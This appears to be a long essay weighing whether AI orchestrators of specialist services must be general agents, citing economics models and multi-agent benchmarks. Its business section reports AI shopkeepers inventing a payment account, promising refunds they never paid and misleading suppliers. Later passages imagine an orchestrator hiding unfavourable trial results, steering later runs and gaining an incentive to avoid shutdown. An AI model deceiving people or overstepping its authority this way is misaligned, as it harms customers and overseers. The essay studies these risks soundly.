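The economy produces more with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, because advisory AI leaves some computing power idle. The least knowledgeable people are better off with AI that only advises, since it helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable people are better off with autonomous AI because they can direct it.

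The model ranks everybody on one scale of knowledge, so its solver knows harder things than the workers do but doesn't know about more fields. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) let people and AI each be better at a different kind of knowledge. They write that the same model could describe two types of AI.

Suppose the patch company uses a chemistry model and a law model. Of every 100 problems, 40 are solvable only by the chemistry model, 40 only by the law model, 10 by both, and 10 by neither. The law model would solve half of a random batch. If the chemistry model tries every problem first, it leaves 50, and the law model solves 40 of those, or 80 per cent, while a second copy of the chemistry model would solve none.

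This arrangement works because the models differ, and neither needs to be a generalist. But some of the ten remaining problems may need a little chemistry and a little law. The two models could solve those only by combining partial answers, and Ide and Talamàs note that current AI systems seem to have difficulty with this. The founder combines partial answers when she weighs the chemists' findings against the lawyers'.

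### Translating between services

A person who translates between salespeople and engineers has to learn both vocabularies, but a foundation model already has them. If developers adapt several specialists from the same foundation model, the specialists also start with a common language.

Cheap translation makes it easier for services to stay specialised. In the earlier example of two patch offices, a translator who cost 5 a day was the best choice only when checking for faults was moderately expensive. A free translator would be better than a shared vocabulary, and better than working separately unless each check cost more than about 53, over half of what a customer was worth. The offices could then help each other while keeping the precise terms that suited their own customers.

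Translation is therefore a weak reason to put a broad model in charge of AI services. Translating requires breadth, but each service could have its own translator, and a translator does not need authority over the people it translates for.

### Settling disputes

A boss's breadth is most useful when specialists exaggerate. In the model by Alonso and colleagues, managers would report truthfully if they cared about both divisions equally.

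An AI service that predicts how long a coating will last may have no stake in whether the company uses the coating. The coordinator would still have to watch for mistakes, but not for self-interested advice. The seller of a service may have a stake, though. If the patch company pays for its regulatory service by the query, the seller earns more when the service recommends further regulatory work. The coordinator then faces the same problem as the founder, so whether this reason for a generalist applies to AI services depends on who owns them and how the company pays for them.

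Even if the AI services reported honestly, somebody would still have to weigh their findings. The chemistry service might correctly predict a fourteen-day patch, and the regulatory service a six-month delay, which leaves the question of whether the extra four days are worth the wait. An AI coordinator needs to know enough about both subjects to understand what the company would gain and lose. It also needs permission to decide, which people can give or withhold however much it knows.

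### What the broad model costs

As an invented example, suppose a broad model costs 10 per unit of work and specialist models cost 1. If specialists do the work and the broad model spends a tenth of a unit coordinating them, each unit costs 1 for the specialists and 1 for the coordination. The total is 2, compared with 10 if the broad model does everything.

When a specialist fails, the broad model can redo the work itself at 10 a unit, or send it back to specialists at 2 per attempt until one succeeds. The table shows the average cost per unit, assuming the coordinator notices every failure.

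| Share of specialist work that fails | Broad model does everything | Broad model redoes the failures | Specialists try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both ways of using specialists remain cheaper until 80 per cent of their work fails. The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. A specialist that fails because it lacks knowledge is likely to fail again.

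Checking for failures also adds to the total. If the broad model spends another 0.3 of a unit checking each piece of work, the total starts at 5 instead of 2, and the advantage ends at a failure rate of 50 per cent when the broad model redoes the failures.

Unnoticed mistakes can matter more than any of this. Suppose that specialists make one in 20 per cent of units and the broad model in 5 per cent. Using the broad model for everything costs 8 more per unit but avoids 0.15 mistakes per unit, on average, so it is worthwhile if each mistake costs more than about 53. A wrong word in an internal memo costs much less than that, but a wrong dose on a glucose patch's label could cost far more.

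The saving also depends on the gap in price. If the broad model's cost fell to 2 per unit, using it to coordinate specialists would cost 1.2 before any failures. With the broad model redoing the failed work, the saving would disappear at a failure rate of 40 per cent. If the broad model's cost fell to 1.1, there would be no saving even if the specialists never failed.

These figures all assume that coordinating needs the broad model. A narrow router that cost almost nothing would bring the total down to about 1 if it sent the work to the right places.

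### Could the centre know enough?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's objection to central planning because it can turn local know-how into data that people can copy and send, and can process far more of that data than a person can. By 2025, some models could already read hundreds of pages or more at once.

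Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each party can put effort into things that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then bargain over what the business earns. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if the bargaining fails, so she gains more from that effort.

If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the café is worth nothing to head office without her. Taking it away from her weakens her incentive and gives head office no better one, so local ownership is more efficient. But if AI can turn her knowledge into data, head office can own the café and the knowledge together. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

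λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ (lambda) measures how much more an effort achieves when head office directs the cafés together. It is not the same as the λ in Lazear's model. The number α (alpha) is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could realise alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6, and it may also be better at lower values.

With more cafés, the result also depends on how many of them head office can keep track of. Suppose there are five cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can handle only two, λ must be above 3.25 to satisfy the condition. If AI lets head office handle all five, λ only has to be above 1.3.

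Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this change in retail. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give out free samples. Walmart's headquarters used sales data from every shop to decide what each should stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers grew from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent.

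Most of that growth came before modern AI, and information technology was only one possible cause. The cookie system is also evidence against the need for a generalist. It could direct every shop from one place because it had detailed data about a narrow business, even though it had no information about anything else.

Other economists also expect AI to favour large firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, so firms with many agents have an advantage. In the *Organizing Intelligence* model, firms at first shrink as AI helps each manager do more. Once AI agents coordinate well enough with one another, a giant AI firm suddenly forms, and it then shrinks as fewer agents are needed to supply the whole market. Neither prediction depends on one agent knowing every field.

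Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People may still handle rare situations better than AI, because there is little data about them. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself, because a signal takes at least several minutes to travel to Earth and back. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may prefer a human judge or coach. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

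### Coordination through a thin protocol

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict nearly the opposite for industries where knowledge changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software. They expect large firms there to give way to many specialised AI agents that work together through a shared protocol, a set of rules for exchanging requests and results. They have a commercial interest in this prediction because they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

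They compare the arrangement to an hourglass. At the top, an interface adapts to each user and turns a request into a plan. At the bottom, specialist agents compete to do the work. The narrow middle passes on instructions, enforces rules about what each agent may do, and checks the results, but it doesn't supervise how the agents work.

Klein and Wieczorek start with the work of connecting services. If twenty services all connect directly to each other, somebody has to maintain 190 connections, but only twenty if each connects once to a shared protocol. Earlier attempts to link company software this way often failed because they forced every program into a fixed format, and the links broke whenever one program changed. Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to avoid this by translating between formats according to what the data means.

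The remaining cost is checking the results. For a task that uses k services, their formula is

cost of checking = b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first part is the cost of checking the services separately. It grows slowly if γ (gamma) is below 1, which means the company can reuse its tests. The second part is the cost of checking that the services' results fit together, and q is the share of services whose results depend on one another. b and d set how much each kind of check costs.

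Suppose that b and d are both 1 and γ is 0.5. If no results depend on one another, going from four services to sixteen raises the effort of checking from 2 to 4. If a tenth of the services are linked, it rises from 3.6 to 29.6. Klein and Wieczorek conclude that the arrangement suits work such as research and drafting, where people can review or reverse the results. They don't expect it to suit bank ledgers or safety-critical systems.

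By this reasoning, the patch company could use a protocol to buy market research or translations of its leaflets. But a protocol would be a poor way to design the patch, because the coating, the casing, the trial and the label depend on one another. This matches Hanson's argument that AI services will merge where their tasks are closely linked.

Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they haven't tested the model against data on firms, and that they assume γ is below 1 instead of deriving it. Their early evidence is anecdotal, including reports that connecting a new tool through a standard protocol takes about the same effort however many tools are already in use.

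The thin middle also depends on a capable interface above it, which has to interpret vague requests, ask for missing information, and show users what will happen before they approve something irreversible. If the founder asks whether to change the coating, the interface has to identify that the question involves the regulator. Klein and Wieczorek remove the broad manager from the firm, but they still need a broadly competent model to talk to the user.

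They also warn that the layer between customers and specialist agents may not stay thin. A company that controls which agents receive work, how customers rate them or what they can charge could become a gatekeeper and take much of the profit. It would then have great power over the specialists without needing to understand their work.

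## How capable and how general must an AI orchestrator be?

An AI orchestrator has to be good at delegating, and experiments suggest that this skill depends only loosely on a model's size or on how well it solves problems alone. They provide much less evidence about how general an orchestrator must be, because almost every one they tested was a foundation model that knew something about most subjects.

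### How an orchestrator handles one request

In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) built a system for running buildings in which one orchestrator directs 11 specialist agents. Each specialist is a language model with instructions for one area, such as cooling equipment or batteries. Together they can use 72 software tools, mostly for setting up, running and analysing a simulated building.

In the worked example, a building manager asks how energy use, cost and comfort would change with a more efficient cooling system and a 20 kilowatt-hour battery. The manager also wants to know whether it would help to cool the rooms by an extra 2°C for two hours in advance. The system deals with the request in six steps:

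1. A front-desk agent turns the question into a clear description of the task.
2. The orchestrator checks that it has the specialists and tools it needs. If something is missing, it can write the instructions for a new specialist.
3. It drafts a plan after reading little more than the names of the specialists and tools. The plan is to simulate the building as it is, then with the new equipment, then with the new equipment and the early cooling.
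4. It reads the full descriptions of only the tools it has chosen, and fills in details such as the battery's capacity.
5. The specialists run the simulations and return their results.
6. The orchestrator combines the results into one answer.

On a simulated August day, the new cooling system used 8.4 per cent less energy, so a cooling specialist alone would have reported a saving. But the building's costs rose by 19.5 per cent, because the battery charged from the grid on a fixed schedule. With early cooling, costs were still 14.3 per cent higher than before. The orchestrator found this by comparing the right simulations, without being an expert on batteries or cooling.

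Splitting the planning into steps 3 and 4 made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues compared this split with one version in which the orchestrator read every tool's full description at once, and another in which it wrote only an outline and let the specialists choose their own tools.

| Average accuracy | Plans everything at once | Plans in two steps | Specialists choose tools |
|---|---|---|---|
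| Choosing specialists | 27% | 72% | 75% |
| Choosing tools | 22% | 69% | 64% |
| Ordering the steps | 22% | 67% | 60% |
| Filling in the details | 34% | 70% | 63% |

All three versions used the same models, but the orchestrator did poorly when it had to read 72 descriptions and much better when it read a few. Part of what seems to be a model's ability to coordinate therefore comes from the design of the system around it. Letting the specialists choose worked almost as well, but took about 36 per cent longer.

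Half the runs scored above 70 per cent, 46 per cent scored below 30 per cent, and hardly any fell in between. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a likely reason. The specialists generally can't see the whole task, so they can't tell when the orchestrator has split it wrongly or picked the wrong specialist. The chemists at the patch company would at least hear about the clinical trial from colleagues, which would give them some chance of noticing a mistake.

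### Does the orchestrator matter more than the workers?

Jiang and colleagues also varied the models, trying each of five as the orchestrator with each of the five as the specialists, which gave 25 pairings. Four were free models with 1.7, 4, 9 and 30 billion parameters. The fifth was GPT-4o mini, a cheap commercial model from OpenAI, which has not published its size. Each pairing handled 53 test requests under all three ways of planning, for a total of 3,975 runs.

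The choice of orchestrator affected accuracy far more than the choice of specialists. With GPT-4o mini as the orchestrator, accuracy was over 90 per cent whichever model served as the specialists. Stronger specialists helped little under a weak orchestrator, because they were doing the wrong tasks. Jiang and colleagues advise developers with a limited budget to spend it on the orchestrator.

Two features of the experiment weaken this advice. First, the scores measured whether the system chose the right specialists, tools, order and settings. In two of the three versions the orchestrator made all of those choices, so it was bound to matter most. Second, the specialists had little to do beyond calling a tool with the right numbers. Their quality would matter more in a company whose chemists have to invent a coating.

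The results don't show that bigger orchestrators are better either. The 4-billion-parameter model had more complete failures than the 1.7-billion one, and in tasks that needed several specialists it chose the right tools 44 per cent of the time, against 57.5 per cent for the smaller model. The 30-billion model did slightly worse than the 9-billion one in several pairings. Jiang and colleagues think that very small models just follow instructions, while mid-sized ones try to plan and do it badly. They add that the largest model sometimes timed out on their computers, and that the 9-billion model had a different developer from the other three free models.

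Specialists departed from the orchestrator's plan in 17 per cent of the runs in which it had specified the tools, and did so more often when they were larger models than the orchestrator. Accuracy was 26 per cent lower in the runs where they departed from the plan. The worst departures were skipping a tool they had been told to use, whereas changing a setting slightly improved the result. This fits a division of authority in which the coordinator decides what to do and the specialist decides the details. However, accuracy may have been lower partly because specialists departed more often from plans that were already bad.

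### Most models are poor at long delegation

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of delegation by putting about 25 different models in charge of the same seven workers, which were based on the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They had already examined failures in four existing kinds of multi-agent system, for research, programming, web browsing and document search, and had attributed only 32 per cent to the workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator.

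Zhu and colleagues built the 679 test tasks backwards from the answers. One task ends with the date 23 March 1942, the birthday of the film director Michael Haneke. To reach it, the orchestrator must have one worker recognise the film *The White Ribbon* and then have another identify its director. Because the researchers knew every intermediate answer, they could check each step as well as the result.

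| Orchestrator | Steps correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 7% |

No model outside the top three completed more than a third of the tasks. If each step succeeds 61 per cent of the time, a task with three independent steps will succeed only about 23 per cent of the time. This compounding of errors is probably why the results are so much worse than those for buildings, where a request needed only a few tool calls and the orchestrator was given the tool descriptions.

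GPT-5 was among the strongest models of 2025 at solving problems but one of the worst orchestrators in this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor result to long internal reasoning. An orchestrator must keep track of the original request and every worker's report, and a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning at each step may lose track of both. When they set GPT-5 to reason less, it used 69 per cent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and got 30 per cent of steps right instead of 25 per cent.

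They also measured how unsure each orchestrator was about which worker to use next. The measure is entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and about 2.8 bits when it considers all seven workers equally likely. Their equation for the average entropy at step *t* has one part that swings up and down and then fades as the task becomes clearer, and another that keeps growing as messages pile up:

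growing part = β × ln(t + 1)

β was 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.37 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so by the fifth step the β term adds about 1.6 bits of uncertainty for Claude and 2.5 for DeepSeek. Zhu and colleagues fitted the equation's six adjustable numbers over six steps, so its close fit is weak evidence that uncertainty works this way.

Replacing the workers' reports with clean, correct evidence shrank the swings in the orchestrator's uncertainty to about a sixth of their former size. So some of what looks like bad coordination is a reaction to confusing reports, and better workers would help. The orchestrators all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may delegate better.

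### Small models that direct larger ones

If delegation is a separate skill, developers should be able to train a small model to do it. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained at the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Conductor has 7 billion parameters and directs much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

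For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a worker, an instruction in plain English, and which earlier answers the worker can see. One question is to write a program that counts how many contiguous stretches of a list contain every distinct value in the list. For the list 1, 2, 2, the answer is two, because the first two numbers and the full list both contain 1 and 2. The Conductor assigns one model to work out an efficient method, then gives that method to another model to write the program.

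Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by trial and error on 960 problems with known answers. A plan earned 1 point if it led to the right answer, half a point if it was well formed but led to a wrong one, and nothing if the computer couldn't read it. Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible instructions but seldom had one worker check another. By the end, it had learned to assign planning, checking and revision without being given a method for combining the workers.

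The Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent over seven tests in mathematics, programming and science, compared with 74.8 per cent for GPT-5, the best single worker. Picking the best worker for each test would have averaged 75.8 per cent, because GPT-5 was not the best on every test, and this accounts for one point of the gain. The other 1.5 points must come from choosing between workers question by question, or from combining their answers. The Conductor also beat workers that had five chances to revise their own answers, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain.

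Two other projects also used small models as coordinators. Sakana AI's *Trinity* (2025) uses one with about 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, the coordinator picks a large model and gives it one of three jobs: thinking about the approach, doing the work, or checking it. NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to choose among search engines, programming tools and other models, rewarding it for both correct answers and low costs. The model scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 35.1 per cent for GPT-5.

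These results count against the idea that the coordinator must be the most capable model. But all three coordinators learned from questions whose answers a computer can check, and most of their tests used the same kind. The patch company has no such answers for training a coordinator to make decisions like the one about the thicker coating. The Conductor's workers were also powerful general models that could interpret a vague instruction or fix a poor one, which a narrow service might not be able to do.

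### Size, skill and breadth

The experiments do not separate an orchestrator's size, skill and breadth. Size is the number of parameters, skill is how well the model splits tasks, chooses workers and combines their results, and breadth is how many subjects it knows something about. A model can be small, skilled and broad at once, as the Conductor seems to be. It started as Qwen2.5, a foundation model, and learned to delegate afterwards.

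| Experiment | What differed at the top | Size | Skill | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Five general models | Bigger was not reliably better | Mattered most, by a measure that favours the orchestrator | Not varied |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 25 general models | A cheaper model matched a larger one | Varied widely, and did not follow problem-solving ability | Not varied |
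| Nielsen and colleagues | One small model, before and after training | 7 billion parameters were enough | Improved with training | Not varied |

A test of breadth would compare two orchestrators of equal size and equal training in delegation, one of which had never read anything about, say, medicine. It would also be a fair test of Drexler's suggestion to leave subjects out of an orchestrator's training. If the narrower model directed medical specialists just as well, the case for a generalist at the top would be much weaker. None of these experiments made this comparison. Jiang and colleagues' orchestrator managed with written descriptions of its tools, which suggests that a good catalogue can replace some knowledge of the subject. But their test requests specified fairly exactly what the user wanted, so the orchestrator never had to realise that an unmentioned specialist was relevant.

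In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested what makes a model a specialist by asking GPT-4o mini to build programs that make predictions from data. Telling the model that it was a data scientist, a researcher or an engineer made almost no difference to its results, but giving it an expert's written procedure improved them greatly. With the procedure and no job title, its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from about 42 to 96 out of 100 on a set of Yelp reviews.

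This evidence suggests that to make a general model work as a chemist, an orchestrator has to supply a chemist's working methods, because telling the model it is a chemist isn't enough. Those methods must come from the orchestrator itself or from someone who knows them and has written them down. The experiment used one fairly weak model, though, and a stronger one might not need to be given them.

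### When is an orchestrator worth having?

Some tasks are done best without an orchestrator. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions and tools the same and tried to give both equal computing budgets. In the table, an orchestrator directs the team and checks its work.

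| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent can read the news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Making an object in the game Minecraft does not divide well, because each move depends on the previous one. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves: look up the recipe, place the stones, craft the wall. A team of agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which all the agents could already see, to another, and used its budget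 on messages.

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule fits their results for software repairs, but command-line work got worse with an orchestrator even though the single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Performance on office tasks improved slightly when the agents discussed the work, although a single agent already did well. Their full formula predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases they held back to test it, but it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

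The orchestrator's checking seemed to help. By one measure, errors spread 17 times as much as in a single agent when team members worked separately, and 4.4 times as much when they had an orchestrator. But this measure did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the teams. The teams' final error rates were mostly just 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

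Agents could work in parallel to research the separate questions that the thicker coating raises, as in the financial tasks. Redesigning the casing around it is more like the crafting task, so a single capable agent might do better there than an orchestrator with a team.

Orogat and colleagues tested networks of 4 to 100 copies of a model with no orchestrator, where each agent could message only the agents it was connected to. In one task, all the agents had to settle on the same value. When every agent was connected to every other, they agreed within three rounds at every network size. No other type of network did this reliably. With 100 agents, one sparse network used about 10.7 million tokens and still failed, while the fully connected one used 2.6 million. But when each agent only had to choose a different colour from its neighbours, every type of network did well.

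Orogat and colleagues' experiment shows that equally capable agents can fail to coordinate because of how they are connected. They write that the network's structure, not the agents' intelligence, governs coordination, but the experiment can't support that comparison because every agent used the same model. Agents using a more intelligent model might have reached agreement in a sparser network, or failed even in a fully connected one.

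As with services that share a protocol, a central agent that heard from everyone and announced the result would need far fewer connections than a full network. This is a good argument for a coordinator, but Orogat and colleagues did not test it, because they left systems with information visible to all agents to later work. The agents were also bad at choosing their own coordinator, and fully connected groups succeeded in electing a single leader only when they were very small.

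### AI systems that run whole businesses

A business is a harder test than a benchmark, because the work lasts for weeks and nobody writes out the tasks in advance. In *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

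The model seldom failed for lack of breadth. It could both find a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk and discuss profit margins, but it failed to apply what it knew, particularly when a customer asked politely. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please.

In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash to set targets and approve spending. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic doubted that the chief executive was the reason. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shopkeeper follow a procedure, such as checking an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a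 price.

Both agents were versions of Claude, so the boss probably shared the shopkeeper's weakness. The shop was also tiny and had few specialists to direct, so it tested an AI manager's judgment more than its ability to coordinate.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The best model ended with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried the same task ended with $844. But in some runs, even good models misread a delivery date, concluded that the business had collapsed, and never recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the models' memory of past events filling up, so a larger memory would not necessarily prevent them.

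Andon Labs later made the simulation harder and extended it to a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an average final balance of about $8,000, partly by promising refunds that it did not pay and misleading suppliers. A high balance shows persistence and commercial skill, but an owner would also want to know how the model earned the money. The simulated business also has only one product line and one decision-maker, so the model does not have to reconcile the views of chemists, lawyers and salespeople.

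### Leading AI agents and leading people

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether coordinating AI agents takes the same skill as coordinating people. In a laboratory experiment, people led teams of AI agents through problems and also led human teams. The researchers randomly assigned each leader to several groups so they could separate the leader's effect from the luck of having good team members.

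The two results were closely correlated (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so people who led AI agents well were very likely to lead people well too. The good leaders asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning, social intelligence and decision-making, but were no better educated than the others.

In the terms used for founders and chief executives, these leaders stood out for general ability and for how they dealt with others. The experiment did not measure whether they knew several fields, and such knowledge would have little chance to matter in short laboratory problems. The results suggest that AI agents respond to good leadership much as people do, but the experiment tested human leaders, and a model leading the agents might succeed or fail for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues' orchestrators are the nearest equivalent,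 and for them the ability to reason at length was, if anything, a handicap.

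## Does a broadly competent coordinator have to be an agent?

Knowing something about every field does not give a system goals. Coordinating might, because the work can last for months and consists of deciding what many other systems do. The argument for putting a general agent at the top of an economy of AI services depends on this point, and in full it runs:

1. Coordinating specialists rewards breadth.
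2. The reasons for this also hold when the specialists are AI services.
3. The breadth has to sit in one system.
4. A broadly competent coordinator is an agent with goals of its own.
5. So the top role in an economy of AI services needs a general agent.

The first three premises hold only in part. Some coordinating jobs don't need breadth, cheap copies of broad models weaken several of the reasons for it, and the members of a group can often supply it together. But even if all three premises were true, and the patch company needed one system that could understand the work of its chemists, engineers, lawyers and salespeople, the conclusion would follow only if such a system also had to have goals of its own.

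The assumption that a broadly competent coordinator must be an agent seems natural because nearly every coordinator so far has been a person. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo points out that the only known general intelligence belongs to a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals, so he expects general AI to be similar. He also thinks researchers will lean towards goal-directed designs out of habit, even if another design works equally well. If he is right about the habit, general agents may become common even if broad coordination doesn't require them.

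Drexler questions the comparison with people in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Animals that failed to protect themselves left no descendants, so evolution built self-preservation into every intelligence known so far. Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks, not for survival. Drexler grants that models can reason about goals and act in goal-directed ways, but regards these as abilities they use when a task requires them. The contrast is weaker for long tasks, because a system that is switched off halfway doesn't finish, and training that rewards finished work might also reward avoiding shutdown.

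### Four parts of an executive's job

The founder of the patch company combines four things that need not go together. She is broadly competent, since she can understand all the specialists. She takes initiative, noticing what needs doing and working on it for months without instructions. She chooses the goals, such as whether to aim for the longest-lasting patch or the cheapest. And she bears the result, because she loses her savings if the patch fails.

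Large companies already divide these among several parties, and a company with an AI orchestrator could divide them differently again:

| Part of the job | Patch company | Large listed company | Company with an AI orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad competence | Founder | Chief executive and senior managers | Orchestrator |
| Initiative over long periods | Founder | Chief executive | Orchestrator, or the people who start each stage of its work |
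| Choosing ends | Founder | Shareholders and directors | The people who own or run the company |
| Bearing the result | Founder and her investors | Mostly shareholders | The company's owners |

The word "agent" can blur the difference between two of the rows. A system that works for six months towards a goal somebody gave it has initiative, like a hired manager. A system that decides what to work for has goals of its own, like an owner. According to the fourth premise, a broad coordinator must be the second kind. That premise could be false even if every good coordinator were the first kind.

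### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

Drexler's standard example is translation, a task nobody has formally defined. Training examples and a measure of success define it instead, and a system can learn more history or chemistry without the task becoming broader. He expected the same to be true of tasks as varied as driving a car and designing a city's transport, though he called it an open question how many tasks are like this.

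Some coordinating is clearly like this. The founder could give an orchestrator the four groups' findings on the thicker coating and ask for a recommendation. The orchestrator would need broad knowledge to understand them all, but it could give its answer and reasons and then stop. It would have no further task that depended on whether she took the advice.

A common argument for expecting goals anyway relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as though it scored every possible outcome and tried to get the highest score on average. A highly capable system would presumably choose consistently, so it would seem to be pursuing something. Drexler replied that the conditions are easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, as does one that scores all outcomes equally or acts only once. A capable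 system can therefore meet the conditions with no goal beyond translating the sentence it is working on.

He also denied that a collection of consistent services must behave like one consistent agent. Suppose three services vote on whether to keep the patch's thin coating, switch to the thick one, or launch with the thin one and switch later.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
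|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Thin | Switch later | Thick |
| Sales | Switch later | Thick | Thin |
| Chemistry | Thick | Thin | Switch later |

Two of the three rank thin above switching later, two rank switching later above thick, and two rank thick above thin. Each service's ranking is sensible, but the majority rankings form a cycle, so no single goal describes the group's preferences. Drexler counted disagreement among services as an advantage for the client, who can have one service criticise another or put the same question to a competitor.

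The example also shows the limits of this reply. The company has to choose a coating, so something has to break the circle, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaker's ranking. If a service breaks it every time, the whole system may start to act on that service's priorities. Drexler accepted that services could combine into something that behaves like a single agent, whether or not anyone intended it. He noted that evolution had produced powerful agents out of lesser ones, and called the unintended case "a real concern".

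### Initiative over months

Ngo accepted that developers could keep many services short-sighted, so that each pursues only its current task, but he doubted they could do this for an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale. Such an overseer would have to carry out complex plans and monitor them, so he thought it would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes". An episode is the period of activity over which training scores a system's results. If the overseer were also goal-directed, it could use all the services under it for its own goal.

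Long projects don't strictly require a long-running system. If the redesign of the patch takes six months, a fresh run of the orchestrator could start every Monday, read the plan and last week's reports, assign the week's work, write notes for the next run and stop. The company would get six months of follow-through without any run lasting more than an hour.

The orchestrator learns different aims depending on how developers score its runs. Suppose a small pilot trial in the first week costs 10 and saves 30 in the fifth month. If developers score each run on that week's costs, the pilot counts as a loss of 10, and the orchestrator learns to skip it. If they score the runs on the whole project, the pilot counts as a gain of 20, and the orchestrator learns to order it. But it then also learns to steer events months ahead. It might word its notes so that later runs, or the founder, stick to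 its plan.

As a compromise, a reviewer could score each Monday's plan when it is made, according to how sensible it looks. The pilot gets credit if the reviewer can see that it will pay off. Drexler hoped that models trained to predict what people approve of could help with these judgments. The orchestrator's own task stays short, but its plans can only be as far-sighted as the reviewer. Whether companies would accept that depends on how much better the unsupervised long-range planner is. Ngo saw his disagreement with Drexler similarly, as a question of how well an overseer built from bounded services could compete.

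An overseer that plans six months ahead may still have a limited goal. "Get the fourteen-day patch approved by June, within this budget" has an end date, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* Drexler argues that doing such a job well means using fewer resources. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself. "Maximise shareholder value" is unbounded because no date or amount completes it.

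A deadline doesn't remove the problem, though. An orchestrator with a 90 per cent chance of getting approval by June might raise it to 95 per cent by doing something nobody authorised, such as leaving an unfavourable result out of the file. The company therefore has to limit the methods the orchestrator can use, as well as its goal.

### Choosing the ends

Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) implies that a chief executive doesn't choose the ends of the business. Knight argued that a business has only one end, to make money, and that its founders settle this before it starts. He held that every later decision concerns means, and that decisions about general policy differ only in degree from those about operating detail. In his view, consumers truly decide the ends.

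Running the patch company can involve choosing ends. The founder might accept a lower profit so that poorer patients can afford the patch, and the choice between a longer-lasting patch and an earlier launch is partly about which patients she wants to help. Knight's view implies that an AI orchestrator could take over everything a chief executive decides without ever choosing an end, which is too simple for this company. Knight thought politics was different from business because voters have to deal with ultimate ends as well as choose capable people, and a company that makes medical devices is somewhere between the two.

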